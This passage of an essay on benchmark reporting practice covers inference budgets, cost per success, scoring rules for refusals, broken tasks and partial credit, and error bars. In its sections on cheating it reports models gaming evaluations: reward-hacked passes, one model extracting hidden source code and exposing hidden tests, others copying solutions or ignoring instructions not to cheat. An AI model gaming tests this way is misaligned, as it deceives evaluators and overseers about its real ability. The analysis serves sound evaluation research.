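| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
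| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the researchers used only 12 of its problems, so each problem is worth more than eight points. The figure for Humanity's Last Exam combines two set-ups. The gain was 15.5 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and 8.3 points when it didn't. Even without feedback, the researchers gave credit if any submitted answer was right, which a user without the answer key couldn't do. When they counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

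The small gain on Terminal-Bench 2.0 depends on the starting budget. McFadyen and colleagues measured it from 7.3 million tokens, the top of the usual range, which starts at about 930,000. In its summary of the same research, AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two programming benchmarks by about 25%. AISI also doesn't say whether that gain is relative or in percentage points. To avoid this confusion, a lab that wants to show how the budget affected a score should report both budgets and the score at each.

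Anthropic's April run used 1 million tokens per task, near the bottom of that range, and Mythos Preview scored 82%. When Anthropic reran the benchmark with corrected tasks and a four-hour time limit, roughly four times the original, the score rose to 92.1%. GPT-5.4 rose from 68.3% to 75.3% under the same changes, so Mythos Preview's lead grew from 13.7 points to 16.8.

Anthropic argued that, under the official time limits, slow servers can lower a model's score and obscure its ability. That justifies publishing the second score, but the first is useful too, since a user with a deadline cares about speed. Because Anthropic changed the tasks and the time limits together, readers can't tell how much of the ten-point gain came from extra time. A third run, with the corrected tasks and the old limits, would have separated the two effects.

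Two models can get similar scores while using very different numbers of tokens. On BrowseComp, Mythos Preview scored only about three points higher than Opus 4.6, but it used 226,000 tokens per task, while Opus 4.6 used 1.11 million, or 4.9 times as many. For someone who runs thousands of searches, the difference in tokens could easily matter more than the three points.

### What a success costs

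Success rates and prices are hard to weigh against each other, so it helps to combine them into an expected cost per success, which is the cost of one attempt divided by the chance that it succeeds. A system that costs $2 per attempt and succeeds 5% of the time needs 20 attempts on average, so its expected cost per success is $40. A system that costs $15 per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time has an expected cost of $25, so it is cheaper per success even though each attempt costs more.

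*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) calculates this figure separately for each problem and treats it as infinite when a model never succeeds. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent. Suppose the 5% is an average over 100 tasks, and the model always solves five of them and never solves the other 95. The cost over the whole set is still $40 per success, but spending more on those 95 tasks will never produce a success.

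The user also has to be able to tell when an attempt has worked. If an expert charges $10 to check each answer, the first system costs $240 per success and the second about $42. The $40 is also only an average. A user who makes 20 attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, has a 36% chance of spending the $40 and getting nothing.

Cost per success is most revealing for dangerous abilities, because a low success rate can make a model seem safer than it is. *When Success Rates Mislead*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, describes a cryptography challenge that a model solved in 1.7% of runs. Each run cost $3.81 on average, so a success cost about $224, which many attackers could afford.

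The successful runs cost only $2.87 on average, because a run stops when it succeeds, while a failing run can go on until it hits its limit. Labs have to include the cost of failed runs, because the $2.87 figure alone would understate the real cost of a success by a factor of 78. When a model never succeeds, Irregular recommends stating how much the evaluator spent before giving up, since failure after $10,000 means much more than failure after $2.

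A better model doesn't always cost less per success. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GPT-5.6 Sol cost about the same per success as GPT-5.5, or slightly more.

Majority voting usually raises the cost per correct answer, as Erol and colleagues found for models released up to early 2025. A vote among ten answers costs ten times as much as one answer. If a single answer is right 30% of the time, the vote can't break even, because it would have to be right 300% of the time. Voting is still useful to people who can't check answers, because they can't retry until one works.

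People who need a system to work every time need a cost measure that counts only the tasks it solves consistently. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, with 20 trials of each task. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per success, about 13 cents. The study also divided each model's total cost by the number of tasks it solved in all 20 trials. On that measure, GPT-5.6 Sol came third, while GPT-6 Astra rose from eighth to second.

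### A curve instead of a point

Cost per success depends on where the evaluator stops each run. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, cost per success fell as the budget grew, because more runs had time to succeed, and then rose as failing runs kept using tokens. A lab could pick the budget that gives the lowest cost, the highest score or the best comparison with a rival. Publishing the score over a range of budgets lets readers see how that choice affects the result.

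On CursorBench, a set of programming tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 73.4% at maximum effort and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67.2%. From those scores alone, readers can't tell whether Fable 5.1 won by spending more. But Anthropic also published a curve of score against cost, which Cursor, the benchmark's maker, measured. At medium effort, Fable 5.1 scored 68.0% for $3.53 per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol's 67.2% cost $5.69 per task. So Fable 5.1 could match GPT-5.6 Sol's score for less money, which is a stronger claim than the maximum scores support.

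A lab can draw a curve without running the benchmark again for every budget. McFadyen and colleagues ran each attempt with a large budget and recorded how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded, so they could count how many attempts would have succeeded within any smaller budget. A curve made this way can never fall, though, because an attempt still counts as a success if the model later abandons the right answer, as models often did on HealthBench. Separate runs at each effort setting use more compute but can reveal a decline, as they did for Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode.

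Runs at the largest budget cost the most, but the expense is manageable for a lab. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens averaged about $10 each, so five runs of 100 such tasks would cost about $5,000. About 8% of AISI's tasks needed more than 10 million tokens, and a test limited to 10 million would have missed them.

If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, the lab should call it a lower bound. McFadyen and colleagues count a score as still rising if the last doubling of the budget adds at least 0.3 points, which is equivalent to one point for each tenfold increase in tokens. In a test with 500 attempts, one or two late successes would be enough to reach that threshold, so it is better to publish the gain itself, with error bars. A lab could write: "The model scored 61% with 10 million tokens per task, up from 57% with 5 million. The score was still rising, so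 it is a lower bound."

A flat curve of score against inference budget doesn't prove that the model can't score higher, because a different harness might make better use of the same tokens. But where doubling the budget changes almost nothing, as on HealthBench, labs can say so in a sentence instead of including the chart.

A fixed budget can still be useful for tracking progress. AISI estimates the length of cyber task, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. For the leading models, raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increases the estimate from about 2 hours to about 14. AISI still uses the lower limit for some comparisons, because without it the models succeed too often for it to calculate the figure. AISI acknowledges that the lower limit understates what the models can do. The lower limit also makes progress look slower, since the trend in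 these estimates over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

### Prices, token counts and serving costs

Labs could object that a cost figure soon goes out of date, and the same work can have two prices on the same day. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Mythos 5.2, and double that in fast mode. A task that takes 1 million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens therefore costs $12 normally and $24 in fast mode.

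Labs should publish token counts next to the dollar figure, along with the prices used and the date, so that anyone can recalculate the cost. The counts should separate new input from cached input, which is usually much cheaper. Anthropic assumed perfect cache hits when it calculated costs for its ProgramBench teams, so a customer whose requests miss the cache would pay more than the reported figures.

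Token counts don't compare well between models. Different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens, and a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model. Mythos Preview used fewer tokens than Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, but it would cost less only if its average price per token were less than 4.9 times that of Opus 4.6. Tokens are best for comparing a model with itself at different budgets, and money is better for comparing two models.

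The price per token can mislead in the other direction. *InfraBench* (2026) ran models three times on 12 tasks in managing computer infrastructure. The most expensive was Gemini 3.5 Flash, at an estimated $193.93, because it used about 228 million input tokens, some 60 million of them in a single attempt. Claude Fable 5 scored higher and cost $57.82. A reader who compared only the price lists could have got the order of costs wrong.

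Labs also reasonably want to keep their serving costs private, since a competitor could learn something from how much hardware a model needs or how many parallel samples a product like GPT-5.5 Pro runs per answer. But a benchmark report doesn't need either number. Customers can already see the list price, the tokens billed and the time an answer takes, so a lab reveals very little by publishing the same figures for its own test. If the model isn't on sale, the lab can still report the tokens and the time.

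## How to count failures, refusals, broken tasks and invalid successes

Graders have to decide whether a run counts as a wrong answer if it hits its token limit before the model has finished. They also have to decide how to score a run when the model refuses the task or cheats to pass it, when the test machine crashes, and when the task itself is faulty. These decisions can change a score by ten points or more, even if the model's behavior stays the same.

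### One set of runs, five scores

Suppose a lab runs a model once on each of 200 tasks. The model passes 120 and fails 50. It refuses or runs out of time on another 20, and the last 10 tasks are broken, with faulty tests or instructions. Someone then reads the transcripts and finds that 6 of the 120 passes came from reward hacking.

| Counting rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count all tasks | 120 of 200 | 60.0% |
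| Leave out broken tasks | 120 of 190 | 63.2% |
| Leave out broken tasks, refusals and timeouts | 120 of 170 | 70.6% |
| Count all tasks, with the 6 hacked passes as failures | 114 of 200 | 57.0% |
| Leave out broken tasks, with the 6 hacked passes as failures | 114 of 190 | 60.0% |

Two of these rules give exactly 60%, so two labs could publish the same score for the same runs even if they disagreed about how to count both the broken tasks and the cheating.

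Leaving tasks out raises a score if the model did worse on them than on the rest, and lowers it if the model did better. That is enough to work out the direction of most of the choices a lab faces:

| Outcome | Scoring options | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Partial completion | No credit, or credit for the share completed | Partial credit raises it |
| Timeout | Count as a failure, grade the unfinished work, or leave out | Counting as a failure gives the lowest score |
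| Refusal | Count as a failure, leave out, or let another model answer | Counting as a failure gives the lowest score |
| Infrastructure error | Count as a failure, leave out, or run again | Running again usually raises it, compared with a failure |
| Unparseable answer | Count as a failure, or accept more formats | Accepting more formats raises it |
| Broken task | Keep, leave out, or repair | Depends on how often the model passed the broken tasks |
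| Success by reward hacking | Count as a pass, leave out, count as a failure, or close the loophole and run again | Counting as a pass gives the highest score, counting as a failure the lowest |

### Refusals, timeouts and crashes

How to count a refusal depends on what the reader wants to know. If they are choosing a product, refusals should count as failures, because a customer gets nothing from them. A run with the safeguards off would be more useful for learning what the underlying model can do.

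Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives enough detail to compare three ways of counting refusals. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, substitute models helped with 23 of 267 tasks after refusals. Fable 5.1 scored 85.02% with that help, and 79.03% when Vals AI counted the 23 tasks as failures. These percentages correspond to 227 and 211 passes. Excluding the 23 tasks would have given the highest score, 211 of 244, or 86.5%, but that score rests on the assumption that Fable 5.1 would have done as well on the blocked tasks as on the others.

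The same assumption is much less believable for timeouts. The tasks on which a model runs out of time tend to be hard, so leaving them out mostly removes failures. This makes 70.6% the hardest score in the example to defend as a headline. A lab that thinks its time limit was unfair can raise the limit and publish both scores. Labs should also state whether they graded whatever the model had written when time ran out, since Arjmandi found passing patches in some timed-out runs.

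Crashes are common in long tests. The evaluation group METR runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all, and often has to restart runs because the testing infrastructure breaks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A restart is fair when the crash had nothing to do with the model. But a model can also cause the crash, for instance by filling up the machine's memory, and restarting that run would erase a real failure. Labs need to have a rule for telling these cases apart and apply it to every model they compare.

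When a grader can't parse a valid answer, the failure can look like a lack of ability in the model. On BenchCAD, which asks for code to reproduce 3D parts, Anthropic noticed that the grader raised an error when models such as GPT-5.5 returned a valid shape as a different type of object than the grader accepted. To its credit, Anthropic changed the grader to accept both types, which helped a competitor, and the official version of the benchmark now includes the change. Anthropic also graded the last block of code in each reply, while the official grader had used the first. This favors models that write a draft and then improve it, and Anthropic disclosed this change too.

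### Broken tasks and the SWE-bench Pro audit

The best-documented case of broken tasks is SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark that OpenAI had recommended after auditing SWE-bench Verified. The top score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of those tasks.

An automated filter first checked each task's instructions, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed those tasks in two ways. In one review, agents built on its Codex tool investigated each task several times. They could run the tests and study the surrounding code, which helped them separate real gaps in the instructions from gaps a competent programmer could fill. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.

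In the other review, five experienced software engineers examined each task. They judged it from the instructions, tests and original solution before looking at the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

The audit sorted the flaws into four types:

- Overly strict tests demand details that the instructions never specified, so they reject working code.
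- Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably infer.
- Misleading prompts point the model toward behavior that the tests reject.
- Low-coverage tests check too little, so an incomplete solution can pass.

One task is to write code that formats a table of contents. The examples in its instructions begin with a single space, but the hidden tests require two, so a model that follows the instructions exactly will fail.

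Unlike the other flaws, low-coverage tests raise scores. The two reviews also differed most on low coverage. The engineers named it as the main flaw in 9.4% of all 731 tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

Models can pass broken tasks, so removing those tasks won't necessarily raise a good model's score. The top model's score of 80.3% is about 587 passes, but the engineers kept only 482 tasks, so it passed at least 105 that they considered broken. Low coverage, which makes a task easier to pass, was the most common issue in about 69 tasks. Even if the model passed all of those, at least 36 of its passes were on tasks whose main flaw should have made them harder.

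As with SWE-bench Verified, good guesses or memorized solutions could explain this. The model may also have found the solutions during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories.

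Removing the 249 broken tasks could put the top score anywhere from 70.1% to 100%, and nobody can narrow this range without knowing which tasks the model passed. The score would be 70.1% if the model passed all 249 broken tasks, because it would then have passed 338 of the other 482. It would be 100% if the model passed only 105 of the broken tasks, because it would then have passed all 482 of the others.

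The audit probably also missed some broken tasks. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and an incomplete solution that passes a weak test is not recorded as a failure.

A lab that looks for broken tasks by reading only failures can find only the mistakes that lowered its score. To find the mistakes that raised it, someone has to read the passes too. Anthropic, for example, reviewed Claude Fable 5.1's failures on DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks written from scratch, with which Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro. The review found that hidden tests had rejected some solutions that were as good as the reference solution or more rigorous. Anthropic doesn't seem to have adjusted the 67.4% score. The finding is useful, but Anthropic didn't say how many tasks were affected.

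A lab that leaves out broken tasks should first look for them among both passes and failures, then remove the same tasks from every model's score and publish the full-set score next to the corrected one. A lab that keeps a faulty benchmark should at least mention the faults. In September, two months after the audit, Anthropic reported 81.2% on SWE-bench Pro for Fable 5.1 without mentioning the audit in its section on the benchmark.

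### Passes won by cheating

In the 200-task example, a few disqualified passes changed the score by three points. Such passes can have a much larger effect when a lab converts its results into another quantity.

METR estimates a model's time horizon, the task length, measured in human working time, at which it expects the model to succeed half the time. It tests the model on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve of success rate against task length. The horizon is where the curve crosses 50%.

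GPT-5.4's successes at first implied a time horizon of about 13 hours. According to OpenAI, human reviewers then found that some of those successes came from reward hacking, and the estimate without them was about 6 hours. Both estimates used the same runs and differed only in which successes counted as legitimate.

The estimate is this sensitive because the test has few long tasks. According to *How to game the METR plot*, an older version of METR's test had only 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours. Passing a few tasks near the top of a model's range can shift the whole curve. METR now warns that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

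The next case was worse. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it slipped code into its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. METR published the estimate under three rules:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
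|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that at 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would have been far ahead of both.

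Discarding the cheating attempts gave the least informative result here. It left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so the interval runs from 13 hours to more than five years of full-time work.

Two good arguments support METR's standard rule of counting cheating runs as failures. Someone who asks for a working program and receives a trick that fools the tests hasn't got what they asked for, and the rule gives developers no reason to tolerate cheating. But a cheating run doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly, since it might have taken a shortcut only because one was available. Counting all such runs as failures could underestimate how dangerous a model could be. METR therefore relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

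It is best to close the loophole and run the task again. If that is too slow or expensive, a lab can publish the score under each counting rule, as METR did. If the scores are close, readers don't need to worry about which rule the lab chose.

The number of disqualified passes is uncertain too. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2026) gave four models internet access while they rebuilt existing programs, and told them not to cheat. Nine AI judges read each transcript and voted on whether the model had cheated by looking up the source code or submitting a wrapper around the original program. The majority found cheating on 20% to 36% of tasks for the three stronger models, but the judges disagreed with one another on 40% to 57% of tasks.

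With disagreement on that scale, a different panel might easily have disqualified 3 passes in the 200-task example, giving a score of 58.5%, or 12, giving 54.0%. A lab should explain who decided which passes were invalid, what they were looking for, and how often they disagreed.

### Partial credit

ProgramBench also illustrates partial credit. Its hidden tests compare each rebuilt program with the original, and Yang and colleagues count a task as resolved only if the new program passes every test. In May 2026, all nine models they tested scored 0%. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks.

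In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 passed an average of 87.6% of the hidden tests. This measure is much more generous than the one that produced the zeros in May, so the two results don't show that models almost mastered the benchmark in four months. Anthropic had also removed the six-hour time limit, left out 34 of the 200 tasks because the original program did badly on them, and ignored any remaining test that the original program failed.

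Anthropic doesn't report an all-or-nothing score, which would count a task as resolved only if Fable 5.1 passed every test. Given the model's average of 87.6%, that score could be anywhere from 0% to 87.6%. It would be 0% if the model passed 87.6% of the tests on every task, and 87.6% if it passed every test on 87.6% of the tasks and no tests on the rest.

A model can pass nearly all the tests and still resolve very few tasks, because resolving a task means passing all its tests, and the median task has 770. If a model had a 99% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, it would pass all 770 about 0.04% of the time. At 99.9% per test, it would pass them all 46% of the time. Real failures tend to cluster, since one bug can break many tests, so the actual chances of passing every test would be higher.

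An all-or-nothing score of 0% for nine models doesn't show which is best, and it would have hidden a good deal of progress. But a database that mishandles one query in twenty is less than 95% as useful as one that handles them all. Yang and colleagues warn that a single failed test can point to a fundamental flaw, and that the share of tests passed is meaningful only for comparing models. Anthropic's figure therefore shows that Fable 5.1 did slightly better than Fable 5, at 86.3%, but not that Fable 5.1 rebuilds seven out of eight programs.

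*Is ProgramBench Impossible?* argues that models can't meet the strict rule because they never see the tests that decide whether a task counts as resolved. Yang and colleagues reasonably reply that a model can run the original program any number of times to find out what it does. They also checked all 200 tasks and found no test that used an undocumented option. According to Snorkel AI (2026), GPT-5.5 fully solved one task a week after the benchmark's launch, so the rule can be met at least sometimes.

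The critics have a stronger case about unreliable tests. Yang and colleagues meant to discard any test that the original program didn't consistently pass, but some seem to have survived. According to the notes to a version of the benchmark for Harbor, a tool for running such tests, even the original programs average less than a perfect score. On the affected tasks, a model could build a flawless copy and still get zero. Anthropic's exclusions largely fix this, so an all-or-nothing score on its 166 remaining tasks would have been fairer than the official one. Anthropic already had the data to calculate it.

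Publishing both a partial-credit score and a full-completion rate takes very little space. For OSWorld 2.0, a set of 108 long computer-use tasks, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 earned 77.9% with partial credit and completed 41.7% of tasks in full. Someone who wants to hand over whole tasks without checking the results needs the second figure. The Harbor version of ProgramBench records three numbers for each task: the share of tests passed, whether the model passed all of them, and whether it passed at least 95%.

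### Error bars

Even after a lab decides how to count these outcomes, the score is uncertain for two reasons. A model may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. The benchmark's tasks are also only a sample of the work people care about, so a different sample of similar tasks would have given a different score.

Running each task more often helps with the variation between runs, but it does nothing about the choice of tasks. The usual measure of uncertainty, the standard error, shows why:

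standard error = √( B/n + W/(n × k) )

Here n is the number of tasks and k is the number of runs of each. B is the variance of the tasks' true success rates, which measures how much they differ in difficulty. W is the average of p × (1 − p), where p is a task's success rate, and it measures how unpredictable a single run is. Adding tasks shrinks both terms of the formula, but adding runs shrinks only the term containing k.

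Two invented benchmarks have 70 tasks each, and a model scores about 50% on both. On the first, the model has a 90% chance of passing each of 35 tasks and a 10% chance of passing each of the other 35. On the second, it has a 50% chance of passing each task.

| | 1 run per task | 10 runs per task | 100 runs per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the tasks easy, half hard | ±6.0 points | ±4.9 points | ±4.8 points |
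| All tasks equally hard | ±6.0 points | ±1.9 points | ±0.6 points |

On the benchmark with easy and hard tasks, increasing the runs of each task from 10 to 100 reduces the error by a tenth of a point. Doubling the number of tasks to 140, with 10 runs of each, would reduce the error to 3.5 points.

In Terminal-Bench-Science, two-thirds of the 70 tasks are either easy or hard for any given model. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 ten times on each task, for 700 runs in total, and reported a score of 52.6%. The standard error was still between 3.5 and 4.5 points for each model it tested. Anthropic explains that most of the uncertainty comes from the tasks, so more runs would barely reduce it. METR describes a similar pattern in its tests on tasks near GPT-5's time horizon. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

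Anthropic contrasts this with Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks and a reported standard error of only 1.6 to 2 points. It attributes the difference to how sharply the science tasks divide into easy and hard, but the way the errors were calculated may also explain part of it. The formula for a simple percentage, which treats all 660 or 990 runs as independent, gives 1.6 to 1.9 points, almost exactly what Anthropic reports. That would be the right error only if the tasks were all about equally hard for the model, as in the bottom row of the table, which is unlikely for a benchmark that ranges from computational biology to formal proofs. The Terminal-Bench error bars probably leave out most of the variation between tasks, and Anthropic doesn't give its formula beside them.

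The right error bar depends on the claim. It has to include the variation between tasks if the claim is about how a model would do on other scientific work, but not if it is about repeating the same test. Terminal-Bench's own evaluation of Claude Fable 5, with three runs per task, gave 21.4% on the science benchmark, compared with Anthropic's 24.7%. Both used the same 70 tasks, so the choice of tasks can't explain any of the gap.

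Comparisons between models are also more precise when the models attempt the same tasks. Unusually hard tasks lower both models' scores, and comparing the models task by task cancels out much of that effect. This matters most when the lead is small. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 52.3%. Even with the smaller error bars, chance could account for this 3.5-point lead. A task-by-task comparison might show whether it does, but readers can't make one from the two averages alone.

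Error bars don't account for the choice of counting rule. In the 200-task example, the 95% confidence interval around 60% is about 53% to 67%, but the same runs give 70.6% under a different rule. Likewise, METR's interval of 5 to 40 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol excludes both of METR's other estimates.

### Outcome counts and per-task results

All this would be much easier if labs published how many tasks ended in each way. For the example, one line would do: "Of 200 tasks, the model passed 114 legitimately and 6 by reward hacking, failed 50, refused 12 and ran out of time on 8, and the other 10 were broken." Readers could then calculate all five scores and choose the one that fits their question. The line would also need a separate count of any tasks the lab removed because the model may have memorized them.

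OpenAI asks outside evaluators to report how many samples were affected by refusals, which successes they disqualified, and how much the result depends on those disqualifications. Labs could reasonably apply the same standard to the benchmark tables they publish when they launch a model.

Readers need the result on each task, not just the counts, to answer questions that come up later, such as what a score would have been without tasks since found to be broken. Anyone with a list of the tasks the top model passed on SWE-bench Pro and a list of the 249 tasks the engineers rejected could replace the range of 70.1% to 100% with a single number.

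A lab can publish per-task results for a private benchmark without revealing anything about the questions. A table of task numbers and outcomes, with one row for each run, is enough for readers to recalculate the error bars and compare two models task by task.

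## How to show what share of a gain comes from post-training

Suppose a lab's new model scores 75% on a benchmark where its predecessor scored 50%, and the lab used the same harness, budget and counting rules for both. A reader doesn't know what produced the 25-point gain. The lab may have pretrained a better model, or improved its post-training in a way that helps with many kinds of work. It may also have had the model practice on thousands of tasks similar to the benchmark's, which can raise this score more than it improves performance on other work.

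The cause of a gain matters to anyone who uses the score to predict how the model will do on other work. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Labs have targeted both areas, and computers can easily check the answers, which suits reinforcement learning. Progress did not speed up in the same way on WeirdML V2, whose set-up has not been a focus of recent training, though Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. It warns that models may not have improved as quickly on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

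Changing the tasks slightly can help detect narrow practice. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a test of two Chinese models on 89 DeepSWE tasks and on versions of them with altered requirements or starting code. On the altered versions, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, so Kimi's lead shrank from 8.0 points to 5.5. The altered tasks may be harder, and results from a model that had never practiced on DeepSWE would have helped rule this out. Even with those results, the test could show only that a gain is narrow, not which stage of training produced it.

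### Comparisons that separate the causes

| Comparison | What the lab holds fixed | What the difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model and finished model | The pretrained model | What post-training added as a whole |
| Old and new post-training on one pretrained model | The pretrained model | What the change in post-training added |
| Old and new model at an equal inference budget | Tokens and attempts per task | How much of the gain remains without extra computing per task |
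| Old and new model after identical practice | Task-specific training | How much of the gain remains once both models know the type of task |

To measure the gain from post-training, a lab needs a fair score for the pretrained model, which has not learned to work as a chatbot. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Alibaba's pretrained Qwen2.5 models on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems. The models did much worse when the questions were in the official chat format. A lab that tested its pretrained model this way would credit post-training with a large gain, part of which was only familiarity with the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained by reinforcement learning should at least beat the original model with a few worked examples in its prompt, since adding examples requires no training.

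Leaked test questions can distort the comparison in the other direction, by inflating the pretrained model's score so that post-training seems to add less than it did. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a pretrained model from Baidu, could write out complete test questions with their answers. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* marked every leaked question wrong, the model's average over 20 benchmarks fell by 16.6 points.

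A lab that builds several releases on one pretrained model can compare old and new post-training without any extra runs. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the pretrained model behind GPT-4o, and that post-training therefore drove 18 months of gains. If these models do share a pretrained model, pretraining can't explain the differences between them. Longer reasoning still could, so the comparison also needs an equal inference budget.

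### Equal practice for every model

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) studies what happens when some models have trained more than others for the kind of task a benchmark tests. The paper uses "training on the test task" to mean using knowledge of a benchmark's tasks during training, without training on the test questions themselves. For example, a lab might add question-and-answer exercises to its pretraining data, or choose the data mixture that gives trial models the best benchmark scores.

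Researchers tested 56 pretrained models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of math word problems. With the same pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by an average of 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and about 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, and the gap on each benchmark fell to half a point, which was not statistically significant.

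Two further experiments support this explanation. Giving practice to only some of the older models created gaps of 8.6 and 22.3 points, similar to the original ones. The other experiment changed the format of two more benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag. Evaluators usually score these by which answer a model finds most probable, and newer models had no significant advantage under that method. When the models had to pick from a list of options, as on MMLU, the newer ones led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. The underlying questions were the same, so the lead is better explained by skill at taking multiple-choice tests than by memorized answers.

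Pretraining may still have been improving models. The researchers compared models at equal compute, and a lab that uses more compute can still get a better model. All 56 models are also old now.

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models, and checked whether the benchmarks then ranked the models in the same order. Average agreement rose from 0.52 to 0.76, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, and agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

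The method is hard to apply to today's leading models. Zhang and colleagues used models of up to 14 billion parameters and benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples, most of them multiple-choice. Another difficulty, which *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) points out, is that fine-tuning one model on different sets of reasoning exercises can produce substantially different scores. The paper proposes giving models equal practice through reinforcement learning at test time, which needs no separate training set. Outsiders still can't do this with a closed model unless the lab lets them train it.

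### Dividing a 25-point gain

A lab that has both its old and new pretrained models can divide the gain by training two extra combinations. Here are invented scores for the model that went from 50% to 75%:

| | Old post-training | New post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Old pretrained model | 50% | 62% |
| New pretrained model | 58% | 75% |

Switching the old model to the new post-training adds 12 points, and then switching to the new pretrained model adds 13. In the opposite order, the new pretrained model adds 8 points and the new post-training adds 17. Post-training therefore accounts for either 12 points (48%) or 17 points (68%) of the 25-point gain, depending on the order, and neither order is more correct.

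The pretraining change adds 8 points by itself and the reinforcement learning change adds 12, but together they add 25. The extra 5 points come from the interaction between them. The lab could truthfully claim 13 points for pretraining or 17 for post-training, depending on which it wanted to promote. These claims add up to 30 points because each includes the same 5-point interaction.

Averaging the two orders attributes 14.5 points of the gain to post-training. This is a reasonable convention, but it hides the interaction, so publishing all four scores, or at least the range of 12 to 17 points, is better.

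The range also needs error bars. If the lab runs each model once per task on a 500-task benchmark and treats the four scores as independent, the standard error is about 3 points for each estimate of post-training's share and about 4.3 points for the interaction. Chance alone could then produce an interaction of 5 points. Comparing the four models task by task should reduce the uncertainty.

These scores still don't show whether post-training taught a broad skill or a narrow one. The lab could run the same four models on a second benchmark that tests the same skill in a different format. If new post-training adds 12 to 17 points on the first benchmark and only 2 on the second, most of the gain on the first probably comes from a narrow skill.

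### When random rewards raise a score

A score can rise during post-training even if the model learns little from it. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct rewards with worse ones, including rewards decided by a coin toss. Their main test model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

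| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| A coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 points |

Only 7.7 of the 29.1 points depended on the rewards being correct instead of random. But random and wrong rewards rarely helped Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes hurt them. On AIME 2025, whose questions were newer than the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

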